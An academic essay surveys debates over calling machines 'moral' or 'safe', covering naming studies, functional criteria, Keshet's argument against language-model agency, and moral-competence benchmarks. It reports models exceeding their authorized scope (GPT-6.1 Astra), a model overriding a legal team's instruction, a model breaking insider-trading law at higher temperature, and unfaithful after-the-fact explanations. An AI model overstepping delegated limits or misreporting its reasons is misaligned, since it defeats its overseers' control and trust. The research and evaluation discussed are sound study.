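Formosa and Ryan's example of a machine that is ethical and not merely safe is a self-driving car facing an unavoidable crash. The car counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group, on the grounds that this will maximise total happiness and that doing so is right. They say the car represents ethics explicitly and adjusts its response to new situations. They admit that its ethical judgement is simplistic, and they don't assume that anyone should build such a car.

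Suppose the car's programmer had named a variable "total happiness" and, following McDermott's test, we renamed it G0034. The car would still compare two numbers and steer towards the lower one. Someone reading the code would find a rule about pedestrians but little evidence of a principle about happiness. A system that could apply the same principle to crashes, medical treatment and broken promises would be a stronger example. Formosa and Ryan give a clear answer to the demand for a distinction between moral and safe machines, but their car barely qualifies as moral, if it does.

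The car also shows why "safe" can be misleading. A pedestrian standing alone in one lane would hardly expect a "safe" car to swerve towards her. Calling the car "safe" hides the fact that somebody decided whose life to put at risk, while calling it "ethical" at least draws attention to that decision. A plain description, such as "steers towards the smaller group if it can't avoid a crash", would be better than either word.

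Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, assess both sides of this debate and find that people use "ethical" inconsistently. People use it to mean that a kettle can harm or benefit someone, but also to mean that a cash machine is reliable. They would just call the cash machine "reliable", and they compare calling it honest to a child calling a cuddly toy good.

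They are right about the cash machine. They then argue that explicit agents can't be ethical either, because these agents follow algorithms and don't choose their own goals. Someone can reject this claim about moral agency and still follow their advice about cash machines.

Together, the defenders show that some machines may need to do more than avoid injuring people. They are less successful at showing that "moral" is a good name for these machines. How much this matters depends on whether the name affects people's judgement.

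### An art program described as a tool or an agent

In 2018, the auction house Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait for $432,500, more than 40 times its original estimate. Publicity for the sale described the picture as the work of an artificial intelligence. The money went to Obvious, the art collective that had selected and printed the portrait, and none went to Robbie Barrat, a young programmer whose published code Obvious had apparently adapted.

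Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, ran two online experiments based on this case. In the first, 127 participants read about a program called ELIZA that made a picture. They rated from 1 to 7 how responsible the program and the people around it were, and answered questions about how humanlike ELIZA seemed. Participants who found it more humanlike than the median gave it an average responsibility rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 among those who found it less humanlike. This is a correlation, so some participants may have described ELIZA as more humanlike because they already held it responsible.

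The second experiment therefore varied how the AI was described. Each of the 320 participants read one of two versions of the story. In the tool version, an artist planned the picture and the software carried out simple commands. In the agent version, the AI was an artist that acted independently. Participants also divided a $400,000 award or fine among the humans.

| Who or what participants judged | Responsibility in the agent version, compared with the tool version | Award or fine in the agent version |
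|---|---|---|
| The AI | Higher (t = 2.59) | Not asked |
| The artist | Lower (t = 3.38) | Lower (t = 5.37) |
| The technologist who created the software | Higher (t = 3.16) | Higher (t = 4.38) |
| The curator | No significant difference | No significant difference (p = 0.077) |
| The people whose images the software used | No significant difference (p = 0.078) | No significant difference (p = 0.27) |

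The t-values in the table, shown without their signs, measure each difference relative to its uncertainty. If the two groups were about the same size, the significant differences in responsibility were between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, which is fairly small, and the differences in money were larger, at about 0.5 to 0.6. Epstein and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0004 for the AI's responsibility, but this doesn't match the t-value. Their other figures imply a one-sided test, which would give a p-value of about 0.005, still a significant result.

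These results only partly support the critics. Describing the software as an agent led people to assign more responsibility to it and less to the artist who used it. But they also assigned more to the technologist, so the description didn't help the developer avoid responsibility. If people judged a floor cleaner the same way, calling it an agent would shift blame from the parents to the manufacturer. Participants ranked the humans in the same order of responsibility in both versions, with the artist first and the curator second.

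The experiment also can't separate the effect of humanlike language from the effect of the software's described behaviour, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. In one story the artist plans the picture, while in the other the software acts independently. It is reasonable to give an artist less credit if she did less of the work, so the experiment may show sensible judgements about two different situations rather than people being misled by the words.

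### Different names for the same system

A better test is to change only the name. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies that did this, with participants mostly from the United Kingdom. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer program", "technical system", "artificial intelligence" and "robot". They rated six properties, such as how complex, familiar, controllable and humanlike the thing seemed. They also compared its ability with a human's on 13 tasks, including predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness.

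The second study, with 622 people, put six of the terms into short stories about a worker called Chris. In one story, the system assigned him to check a machine part in a factory. In the other, it evaluated his performance in a customer service centre from recordings of his calls. Some participants read about a human manager instead. Everyone then rated how fair the decision was and how much they trusted it, and answered questions about the fairness of the procedure.

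Langer and colleagues report that the term used for a system affected how people perceived its properties, such as its complexity, and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. Only the term varied between the stories, so these differences can't come from what the system did. This is more direct evidence than the art experiment that a name matters.

The studies are still limited evidence about the word "moral", which was not one of the ten terms. They also measured trust and fairness rather than blame. Only about 40 participants saw each term in the first study, and about 40 saw each combination of term and story in the second, so small differences would have been hard to detect. The researchers excluded people who couldn't remember which term they had seen, but many readers outside an experiment skim, and a term they barely notice may affect them less.

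Participants who liked engaging with technology were less likely to see the systems as humanlike. If machine ethicists share this tendency, they may be among the people least likely to misread the terms they choose, and so might underestimate the problem.

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* studies responsibility, but varies the software rather than its name. In the experiment, 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore judged someone who had produced helpful or harmful content with a standard language model, with a model personalised on that person's earlier work, or without AI. Participants generally gave users more credit for helpful content when the model was personalised. The type of model had no significant effect on blame for harmful content, with a partial exception among Chinese participants. British participants blamed people more for harmful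 content produced with either type of model than for harmful content produced without AI.

These results show that the same change can affect credit and blame differently, though they don't show what would happen if the same model had a different name. Researchers who test the word "moral" shouldn't assume that it affects both in the same way. They can also consider alternatives besides "tool" and "agent". *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* describes a framing of AI as a "collaborator", in which the software contributes to a work but the human remains the main source of intention and accountability.

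Researchers could test the critics' claim directly by showing three groups of parents the same video of a floor cleaner stopping near a doll at the top of the stairs. They would call it a "moral robot" for one group, a "safe robot" for another and a "robot that stops near people" for the third. They could then ask how long each parent would leave the robot alone with a toddler, and who should pay if the toddler fell. If all three groups gave the same answers, the Trojan horse argument would lose much of its practical force, although "moral" might still be an inaccurate description.

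### Electronic persons

A similar problem arose in European politics over the word "person". In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a special legal status for robots in the long run. At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. This was only a recommendation, and it did not give any robot a new status.

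Experts in robotics, law and other fields objected in an open letter to the Commission in 2018. They thought that the proposal overestimated what even advanced robots could do, and that science fiction and sensational press reports had distorted people's view of robots. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model, because a robot with the status of a natural person would have human rights, and the company model depends on human beings to represent and direct the company.

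The dispute was partly about what "person" means. In law, a company is a person because it can own property and owe money, and nobody has to believe it has a mind. Bertolini and Episcopo distinguish two reasons for giving a robot legal personality. One is that its own characteristics, such as autonomy, make it a subject rather than an object. The other is that the status would be useful, for example by separating the assets that pay for accidents from the owner's other property.

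Suppose a law made the floor cleaner a legal person with an insured fund that would pay compensation if the cleaner pushed a toddler down the stairs. If lawmakers had created this status only to simplify payment, it would have no further implications for how we should treat the cleaner. But if they had created it because they thought the cleaner was responsible for its actions, someone could reasonably ask whether it also had rights, and whether its owner was still allowed to switch it off.

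Bertolini and Episcopo find no reason in the nature of present robots to treat them as legal subjects, but they think a narrow form of legal personality could be useful for particular machines. The Parliament's idea never gained momentum, and they report that its own proposal of October 2020 seems to rule out treating robots and AI systems as legal subjects at all. They consider some of the later rejections surprisingly sweeping. A duller name, such as "insured liability fund", might have led people to judge the useful part of the idea more fairly.

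## What the terms mean for language models

A large language model learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Unlike most of the machines in these disputes, which could not explain themselves, it can produce a moral argument about almost anything. Developers now let such models act as well as write. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and uses this feedback to adapt its actions. It describes an "agentic" language model as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, passes its commands to tools and keeps track of the task.

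Neither definition mentions morality. A floor cleaner would fit both if its manufacturer connected its camera to a language model, let the model's text control the wheels and fed the results back to the model. If someone asked why a toddler should not be left alone with the cleaner at the top of the stairs, it could also produce a thoughtful essay in reply.

### Why the older definitions fit badly

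Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents depends on whether a machine uses ethical considerations to choose what it does. People could check this in some earlier programs, such as the Andersons' MedEthEx, which applied four principles of medical ethics in logical steps that a reader could follow. Brophy (2025) points out in *Black Box Deployed* that most older criteria for artificial moral agents assumed a design of this kind.

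Developers choose a language model's training text and reward some answers over others, and training adjusts billions of numbers, so nobody writes the model's rules line by line. Investigators who try to trace each rule to the person who supplied it will find the developers who chose the data and rewards, but perhaps nobody who wrote a rule about toddlers. Those developers may still be responsible for the model, but through choices much more general than the one that caused the accident.

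Moor also suggested asking a machine to justify its decisions. Language models do this very well. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026) that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, including that in the New York Times's Ethicist column. But a model can produce a reason that had nothing to do with its answer. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that a "chain of thought", the text some models write before they answer, isn't necessarily a faithful account of the computation behind the answer.

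The talking cleaner might stop because the carpet is darker near the stairs, then write that it stopped to protect the child. This explanation would be false, but it would sound like one from an explicit ethical agent.

### Brophy's functional criteria

Brophy responds by judging language models on their observable behavior. He assumes that they are not moral agents and describes them as "simulating moral agency". He sets responsibility aside, saying that it probably lies with designers, companies or regulators. He asks whether a system behaves well enough for people to use it where its decisions matter morally, and he proposes ten criteria and suggests ways to measure them.

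| Criterion | What the system must do | How Brophy would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Stay within the range of ethically defensible human responses | People, including expert panels, rate how it handles dilemmas |
| Context sensitivity | Respond to the social and cultural details of a case | The same raters judge whether its responses fit the context |
| Normative integrity | Keep to a defined set of values despite biases in its training data | Audits of the data, stress tests and checks for consistency |
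| Metaethical awareness | Recognise reasonable moral disagreement and its own limits | Ambiguous questions, with a check for signs of uncertainty |
| Systemic resilience | Keep behaving well under attack or when it meets unexpected input | Testers deliberately try to make it misbehave |
| Trustworthiness | Perform well enough to justify people's reliance on it | Results on other criteria, user surveys and observed reliance |
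| Corrigibility | Change when humans correct it | How quickly and effectively it changes |
| Partial transparency | Give useful insight into its decisions | The clarity, consistency and usefulness of its explanations |
| Functional autonomy | Do complex tasks within ethical limits, without constant supervision | Tasks completed without frequent human help |
| Moral imagination | Find sound responses to new dilemmas and, ideally, criticise bad norms | Qualitative assessment of its answers to unfamiliar cases |

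Resilience, corrigibility and functional autonomy are the easiest to measure, because testers can count successes. For example, they could leave notes on the floor telling the cleaner to ignore its rule about stairs, and record how often it obeys the notes. They could also tell it not to vacuum beside a sleeping baby, and check whether it does it again.

Testers can also score concordance and context sensitivity, but those scores depend on the raters. Scoring normative integrity requires somebody to choose the values first. A model could do well on metaethical awareness by adding "reasonable people disagree" to every answer, so testers would also need questions on which reasonable people agree. Trustworthiness partly summarizes other criteria, so a total score would count some evidence twice.

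Moral imagination is the hardest to measure, and it can conflict with concordance. Brophy's example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although his society has taught him that this is wrong. A model trained on texts from that time might condemn Huck, and a panel of respectable citizens of the time might have given its answer the top score. Brophy wants a model that would judge better than the panel, but only people whose moral views were also better than the panel's could recognise that it had succeeded.

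Brophy admits that the criteria are partly aspirational and that current tools can't rigorously guarantee moral competence. A bigger problem is his idea of "sound confabulation", an explanation that justifies a model's decision well but doesn't describe what caused it. He considers such explanations legitimate, partly because psychologists have found that people also often construct moral reasons after making an intuitive judgement.

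This works if we only want to know whether a decision can be defended. A hospital committee could read the model's argument for a treatment and accept it on its merits, wherever it came from. But Brophy also says these explanations help people find and fix faults, and for that they need to be true. An engineer who believes the cleaner's explanation about protecting the child won't check the carpet. If the family then buys a pale carpet, the cleaner may no longer stop.

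Brophy expects critics to call this "moral fakery" and compare these systems to an actor who portrays virtue without having any. He accepts the comparison, provided the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. His title calls the systems "artificial moral agents", although he assumes they are not moral agents. Here, "artificial" means something close to "simulated".

### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

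Brophy leaves it to others to argue that language models lack moral agency. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, supplies such an argument, starting from how a model produces text. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The model first gives every possible next token a score, z. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T),

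where the sum covers all the possible tokens. The program then usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. T is the "temperature", which controls how much the draw favours the likeliest tokens.

Suppose the cleaner's model has two options near the stairs and, at a temperature of 1, gives "stop" a probability of 70 per cent and "continue" 30 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "stop" rises to about 84 per cent, and at 2 it falls to about 60 per cent. If the cleaner stops on Monday and continues on Tuesday in exactly the same situation, the probabilities were the same on both days and only the random draw differed.

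Keshet argues that this kind of variation is not choice, and that language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility. His argument goes as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
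4. Language models lack both of the things in step 2.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

A state has intrinsic intentionality if it is about something for the system that has it. When you look into a yard and think "there is a dog", your thought means something to you, and you are mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that reads 22 degrees has only derived intentionality, because people give the reading its meaning. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned. Someone who makes a promise can later recognise that she has kept or broken it. According to Keshet, a language model has no standpoint from which to make a commitment or recognise that it has failed to keep one.

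His conclusion agrees with Himma's, but he bases it on commitment rather than on whether a machine could feel pride or shame. His conclusion is also compatible with Brophy's position, because a system that owns no commitments could still meet all ten functional criteria.

Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but this doesn't show that a system containing randomness can't choose. A committee that draws lots between two equally good candidates has still chosen to hire somebody. Developers can also remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token, and Keshet still wouldn't accept that the model was choosing. His argument therefore depends mostly on step 4.

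### His replies, and where critics can resist them

Functionalists may say that a model has beliefs or intentions if its internal states play the right roles. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it, or turn its outputs into its own commitments.

But most functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment with a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered the representation, the model's behaviour changed. A state that tracks the board and affects behaviour has the kind of role functionalists look for. Freire and colleagues warn that such findings don't establish understanding in the human sense. Keshet could say that the board still means nothing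 *to the model*, but he doesn't explain how we could tell, and a functionalist will suspect that there is no further fact to find.

Compatibilists think an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it, as long as the agent responds to reasons in the right way. Keshet accepts this account of freedom but denies that language models are free in this sense. He says that statistical correlations govern their behaviour, and that the models don't recognise reasons as reasons or endorse what they write.

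A model that works statistically could still respond to reasons. Nerve cells follow physical laws, and a person made of them can respond to reasons. A compatibilist would ask whether the model's behaviour changes when the reasons change and stays the same when they don't. Researchers can test this, and a poor result would support Keshet's argument better than a description of softmax does. Good results wouldn't show that a model met his second requirement, that an agent regard its actions as its own.

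Some of his technical evidence is also incomplete. He writes that developers don't use sampling during training, which is true when a model learns to predict existing text. In later stages, though, developers commonly sample answers from the model and reward the better ones. Prediction is therefore not the only thing that shapes the model's behaviour, although this training doesn't give it commitments.

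Keshet's example of missing commitment has a similar weakness. A model may write that people ought to keep promises, then justify breaking them in another conversation, and be unable to reconcile the two. But a harness can store the model's earlier statements and present them again later, so the combined system could detect the conflict and correct itself. Keshet would probably call this bookkeeping rather than commitment, which seems fair for a cleaner with a text file of past promises. It is less clear what he would say about a system that kept its promises for years, even when this hindered its other goals.

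### Claiming only competence

Many researchers now avoid this dispute by limiting their claims or tests to moral competence. Freire and colleagues define it as the capacity to identify and weigh morally relevant considerations and produce judgements that fit the context. They say moral agency also requires acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility. They treat moral status, or being a moral patient, as separate from both.

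The new term already has several meanings. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as "the ability to act in accordance with moral principles". A robot cleaner that stops near toddlers because of a cheap sensor arguably has that ability within its narrow task. May calls producing appropriate outputs for any reason moral performance, and reserves competence for producing them *because of* morally relevant considerations. In his sense, the cleaner performs well but isn't competent.

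May helped write a roadmap for measuring competence, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities. It names three difficulties:

- The facsimile problem is that a model may repeat moral reasoning from its training text instead of working through the case. The roadmap recommends questions that a model won't have seen, such as a strange case of artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother.
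- Moral multidimensionality is the problem that many considerations interact, and only some of them matter morally. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but less so if you are planning a surprise party. It makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday.
- Pluralism is the problem that there may be no single correct standard to measure against. In May's account, morality varies between cultures and areas of life, so we may need separate tests for different cultures. Freire and colleagues place the variation inside the model, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives.

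These two accounts of pluralism require different evidence. We need to compare a model with people in different cultures to find out whether it suits those cultures, but we can check whether it has a stable view by comparing its own answers. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models' judgements of real dilemmas with people's. The models agreed with people when people mostly agreed with one another. When people were divided, the models captured less of the variety in their judgements and relied on a narrower set of values.

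*Position* (2026) argues that a test of values alone is incomplete under any standard, because a model must also work out what its values require in practice. For example, a cleaner could rank children's safety first and still not realise that this means staying away from the stairs.

### Comparing a model with itself

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model keeps identifying the same moral features of a case when irrelevant details change. Because the test compares a model with itself, we don't have to decide which moral view is correct. It also avoids using another language model as the judge, which would be reliable only if it already had moral sensitivity.

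In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) apply a similar idea to decisions. They gave nine models three scripted jobs, each ending in a choice between two defensible actions. In one, a monitoring program detects a chemical leak, and an engineer asks it to intervene, but it has instructions to wait for approval. In another, a technical-support agent must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer asks a financial company how it uses data, and the model can answer directly or send a link to the policy.

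The researchers wrote five versions of each story with the same moral content and raised the stakes in five steps. They also wrote versions in which everyone involved agreed on one action and had authorised it. They ran each model 10,500 times. In the table, p is the share of runs in which the model took a particular action at a given level of stakes, and c is the share of correct decisions in the versions where everyone agreed. The last column gives the score of an imaginary model that always takes the same action.

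| Property | Calculation, leaving out corrections for chance | Model that never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 1 minus the spread between wordings, as a share of the largest possible spread | 1 |
| Monotonicity | Net change in p as the stakes rise, divided by the total movement up and down | 1 by convention |
| Decisiveness | 1 − 4 × the average of p(1 − p) | 1 |
| Pareto viability | 2c − 1 | 0 |

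The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four numbers, with negative Pareto viability counted as zero. A model that never varies its response is right in half of the versions with agreement, so it scores zero overall. A cleaner that stops near people and stays there even when everyone wants it to move would fail in the same way.

None of the nine models met all four conditions in all three jobs. Their average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Rewording the story changed how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points, and by more than 50 points in at least one case for eight of the nine models. Doing well in one job didn't predict doing well in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data policy.

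Keshet's reply to compatibilists needed evidence about how models respond to reasons, and much of this evidence supports him, because a difference in wording is not a moral reason. But GPT-5.4, which had the lowest average, made the right decision every time in the data-policy versions with agreement, so it did respond to some considerations that mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite fault. It favoured openness so consistently that it insisted on giving customers details even after the legal team said the internal documents contained errors.

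Libert and colleagues suggest that systems like these are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned with human values. This is a strong conclusion to draw from three scripted jobs. Most of the runs also involved dilemmas with two defensible answers, where inconsistency is less alarming than in a clear case. The researchers didn't test whether people would be more consistent. A high score also doesn't show that a model acted for good reasons. Some models scored well on the chemical leak by doing what the engineer asked, however serious the leak was.

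The randomness in how a model chooses its words, which is controlled by a setting called temperature, also affects its behaviour. In a separate test based on a scenario about illegal insider trading, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3 per cent of runs at a temperature of 0 and 53.3 per cent at 0.6. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature. Whoever sets the temperature can therefore make some models far more likely to misbehave without changing what they have learned. This is a good reason to judge a whole product rather than the model inside it.

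### Models as moral assistants

A model can also help people think through a moral problem without deciding anything itself. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) tests models for this role, which it calls "artificial moral assistant" and shortens to AMA. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) uses the term "artificial moral advisor". AMA can now stand for an agent, an assistant or an advisor, and only "agent" suggests that the machine might be to blame for what happens.

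Galatolo and colleagues think an assistant should show its reasoning so that the user can make up her own mind. The assistant first turns an abstract value into a precept for the situation. They call this step abductive, because the model has to find a precept that would count as honouring the value. The assistant then checks whether an action satisfies the precept, which is a deductive step. In one of their cases, a terminally ill patient wants a doctor to help him die. The value of sanctity yields the precept "uphold the sanctity of life", and helping him die would violate it.

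The researchers used two OpenAI models to generate the cases and both good and bad reasoning about them, and had people judge that reasoning. They then tested 18 versions of open models from the Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families. In one part, the models rated existing reasoning, and the researchers compared these ratings with the human ones. In the other, the models wrote their own reasoning, and a smaller trained model judged it.

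Qwen 2.5-32B had the best combined score, about 62, just ahead of Gemma 3-12B. Models generally did better at applying precepts than at deriving them. When Gemma 3-12B wrote its own reasoning, the judge accepted 98 per cent of its applications and 80 per cent of its derivations.

The gap between derivation and application is plausible, but it partly reflects how the researchers measured it. When rating existing reasoning, models had five options for derivations and only two for applications, so guessing would succeed more often on applications. The smallest Llama model was better at writing derivations, although Galatolo and colleagues say that every model did worse at derivation. The judge was right only 75 per cent of the time on both tasks, so a score of 98 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The researchers also left out closed models and those designed to reason at length, so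 the results provide little evidence about the strongest systems.

Their choice of role does avoid the question of agency because, as they point out, advice can be valid whether or not an ethical agent produced it. If the talking cleaner told the parents to fit a stair gate, the parents could check the advice without deciding whether the cleaner was an ethical agent.

### How two developers describe their models

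Developers have to describe what they want from a model before anyone can test it, and their documents combine several kinds of claim. Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. OpenAI periodically revises its Model Spec, and the OpenAI entries below come from versions published in 2025.

| Kind of claim | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
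| Required behaviour | "Hard constraints", such as never giving serious help to someone building a weapon meant to kill large numbers of people | The "intended behavior" of models, with a "chain of command" that settles whose instructions take priority |
| Character | Claude should be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" | Mostly expressed as instructions, such as "Don't be sycophantic" |
| Moral status | Claude's moral status is "deeply uncertain" | The model should not claim confidently that it is conscious, or that it isn't |

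Testers can check required behaviour most directly. They can ask for help with a weapon in a thousand ways and count the refusals.

Words about character are harder to test, but they cover situations that nobody has listed. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would also like engineers to avoid phrases like "virtuous agent." Anthropic uses the phrase for something it hopes to bring about, not to claim that Claude already meets Himma's conditions or deserves blame, but a reader who sees the phrase alone could easily miss this. OpenAI's wording is less likely to be misread this way, although an instruction not to flatter people also describes a trait that we would call honesty in a person.

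The claims about moral status concern whether anyone could wrong the model, not whether the model can do wrong. Anthropic's uncertainty about Claude's moral status doesn't make Claude any more answerable for its actions or excuse Anthropic for them.

### Keeping GPT-6.1 Astra back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

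This was a judgement about conforming behaviour. A developer needs three things to make it: a statement of what the model may do, a record of what it did and a view about how many violations are too many. The developer doesn't need to know whether the model chose to exceed its authority, understood that it had done so or owned the action in Keshet's sense. Brophy and Keshet could both have supported the decision, and so could somebody who thought the model was a moral agent, since we also keep people out of jobs in which they regularly exceed their authority.

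Humans have to decide what counts as "reliably." If the talking cleaner has permission to clean only the hall and strays onto the landing once in a thousand rounds, its manufacturer has to decide whether that is acceptable in a house with a toddler. The manufacturer also has to decide how to treat straying for a good reason. The cleaner might leave the hall to block the toddler's way to the stairs and write a convincing explanation afterwards. Under a strict specification, this would be as much a violation as leaving to reach some dust. If the manufacturer wants to allow rescues, it has to explicitly authorize them and test whether the cleaner can distinguish real rescues from pretexts for leaving the hall.

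## Proposals for a common vocabulary

If the manufacturer of the floor cleaner printed "Our cleaner is an artificial moral agent that protects toddlers near the stairs" on the box, an engineer, a lawyer and a parent could each read the sentence differently and find a published definition to support their reading. Several researchers have therefore proposed changes to the vocabulary.

Defining the term at the start doesn't always prevent confusion. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues use an earlier survey's definition of an AMA as software or a robot that can behave morally or at least avoid behaving immorally. They add that a moral agent must be accountable and deserve praise or blame, citing Floridi and Sanders for accountability and Himma for praise and blame. But Floridi and Sanders use "accountable" to mean only that the agent is the source of some good or evil,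 which requires far less than deserving praise or blame.

Reiter and colleagues also adopt Floridi and Sanders's three criteria but change one. They explain adaptability as the ability to handle varied situations, whereas Floridi and Sanders meant that experience can change the agent's rules. A cleaning robot with a fixed program that could handle every kind of staircase would be adaptable in the new sense but not in the original.

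### Dropping the disputed words

Tolmeijer and colleagues needed a neutral label for their survey, which covers 49 papers describing 48 machines. They searched for the papers using seven phrases, including "artificial morality", "roboethics" and "computational ethics". They rejected "moral agent" because Moor never defines it and because people can dispute whether an aircraft's autopilot, for example, is an agent. They also found that "autonomous" had various meanings in the systems they surveyed. They expand AMA as "artificial moral agent" when they introduce it and as "autonomous moral agent" when they reject it.

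They use "ethical machine" instead, for any machine in which somebody has implemented some form of ethical theory, implicitly or explicitly. This suits a survey, because readers can compare the 48 machines even if their builders disagree about agency. But the dispute then shifts from agency to what counts as implementing a theory. A cleaning robot that stops near people might contain a small piece of duty-based ethics or just a safety feature. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues avoid this question by using "ethical" for expectations about behaviour rather than for theories.

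The surveyors also had trouble identifying the theories. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified each system over several rounds but couldn't agree on four papers, which they labelled "Ambiguous". They sent a draft to 45 of the systems' authors. Eighteen replied, and 12 of those suggested changes or extra citations, mostly minor. The term "ethical machine" is also a problem for anyone investigating an accident, because it doesn't indicate who is responsible.

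Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, isn't sure that "machine ethics", the name of the field, refers to one consistent thing. In weak senses of the term, a machine could have an ethics without reflecting or even acting, which we wouldn't normally consider enough. In strong senses, the machines would be responsible agents, and there may be no such machines. He therefore discusses how people should use AI and whether machines could be moral agents, but doesn't discuss machine ethics separately.

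The lack of existing examples isn't a serious objection to the strong sense. Nobody has built a town on Mars, but we know roughly what one would be, and a clear definition would help us recognise one. Müller's objection to the weak senses is more persuasive. He suspects that some authors conclude from machines' ethically relevant actions that we need an ethics for machines. By that reasoning, we would also need an ethics for bridges, since it matters whether they collapse.

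Müller also says that a problem belongs to AI ethics only if we don't readily know what is right. Everyone knows that a cleaning robot shouldn't push a toddler down the stairs, so preventing this would be a technical problem. Whether the robot may film the family all day to prevent it would be an ethical problem. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't provide a name for a machine that can handle some ethical problems without being responsible for its answers.

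### Asking which practices machines should join

Behdadi and Munthe call the debate over artificial moral agents "conceptually confused and practically inert". They doubt that its participants are all discussing the same concept, and they think the many new variants, such as "surrogate agency", "virtual responsibility" and "quasi-responsibility", have added to the confusion. They propose asking how far machines should take part in practices where we normally treat the participants as moral agents, instead of which conditions a machine must meet to be one. They think we can ask this without using the term "moral agent".

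Blaming, apologising and promising are practices of this kind. After an accident on the stairs, the parents could ask who should apologise, who should pay, and whether anybody should accept the cleaner's own account of what happened. They could answer these questions without agreeing on whether the cleaner has intentions.

Behdadi and Munthe also show how a definition can settle an ethical question without an argument. Many people think that someone who does wrong freely and knowingly deserves blame. If we define the cleaner as a moral agent that can do wrong but can never be blameworthy, we rule out this view without showing that it is mistaken.

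The same problem affects one proposed solution to "responsibility gaps", harms for which neither the machine nor any human seems responsible. Some authors suggest that a human could agree to take responsibility for what the machine does. But if the cleaner were a moral agent that deserved blame, its owner couldn't remove that blame by volunteering, just as a mother can't become guilty of her adult son's theft by offering to take his place. She could pay the damages, which may be all the victim needs. Whether payment is enough is an ethical question that Behdadi and Munthe want people to debate openly.

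Behdadi and Munthe's approach leads to what they call a demarcation problem. If only those who can explain their conduct may be blamed, we exclude a simple cleaning robot, but also some people with brain injuries whom we may want to include. If we require only that participants change their behaviour when corrected, we include more people but also many machines. Behdadi and Munthe say they don't know how serious this problem is.

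If we decided who is responsible by what is useful to society, we might be justified in holding a machine responsible when blaming it was useful. But we would then need to explain why we shouldn't hold an infant responsible whenever that was useful too.

This approach doesn't completely eliminate the term "moral agent." We need some idea of moral agency to see that blaming belongs on the list of practices and vacuuming doesn't, but a rough idea may be enough.

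### Dividing agency into several kinds

Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, keeps the word "agency" but separates four concepts that people often confuse:

- *Moral agency* is the capacity for intentional action grounded in an understanding of norms and in accountability.
- *Artificial agency* is behaviour that appears goal-directed but derives from programmed or trained objectives.
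- *Delegated agency* is artificial agency that people have authorised and limited for a specific purpose.
- *Moral authority* is the legitimate capacity to make decisions that carry normative weight.

On this account, AI systems can have artificial agency and exercise delegated authority, but they don't have moral agency. The people who design them and delegate to them remain responsible.

Radanliev develops this view partly through old stories about artificial protectors, such as Talos, the mechanical guardian of Greek myth, and the Golem, a clay figure in Jewish folklore that people could deactivate. He asks what authority people gave each one, how they could stop it and how it could fail. A buyer could ask the same questions about the floor cleaner, and the answers would be useful even to someone who rejects the four definitions. The machine is allowed to clean the hall, anyone can switch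 it off, and it may fail by mistaking a toddler for an object.

"Delegated agency" is probably the most useful of the four terms, because it draws attention to limits that somebody has set. If the cleaner is allowed to clean only the hall and strays onto the landing, it still shows artificial agency but has gone beyond what its owner delegated. We can describe the failure this way without accusing the cleaner of disobedience. We still have to decide whether to blame the parents who delegated the task or the designers whose software let the cleaner stray.

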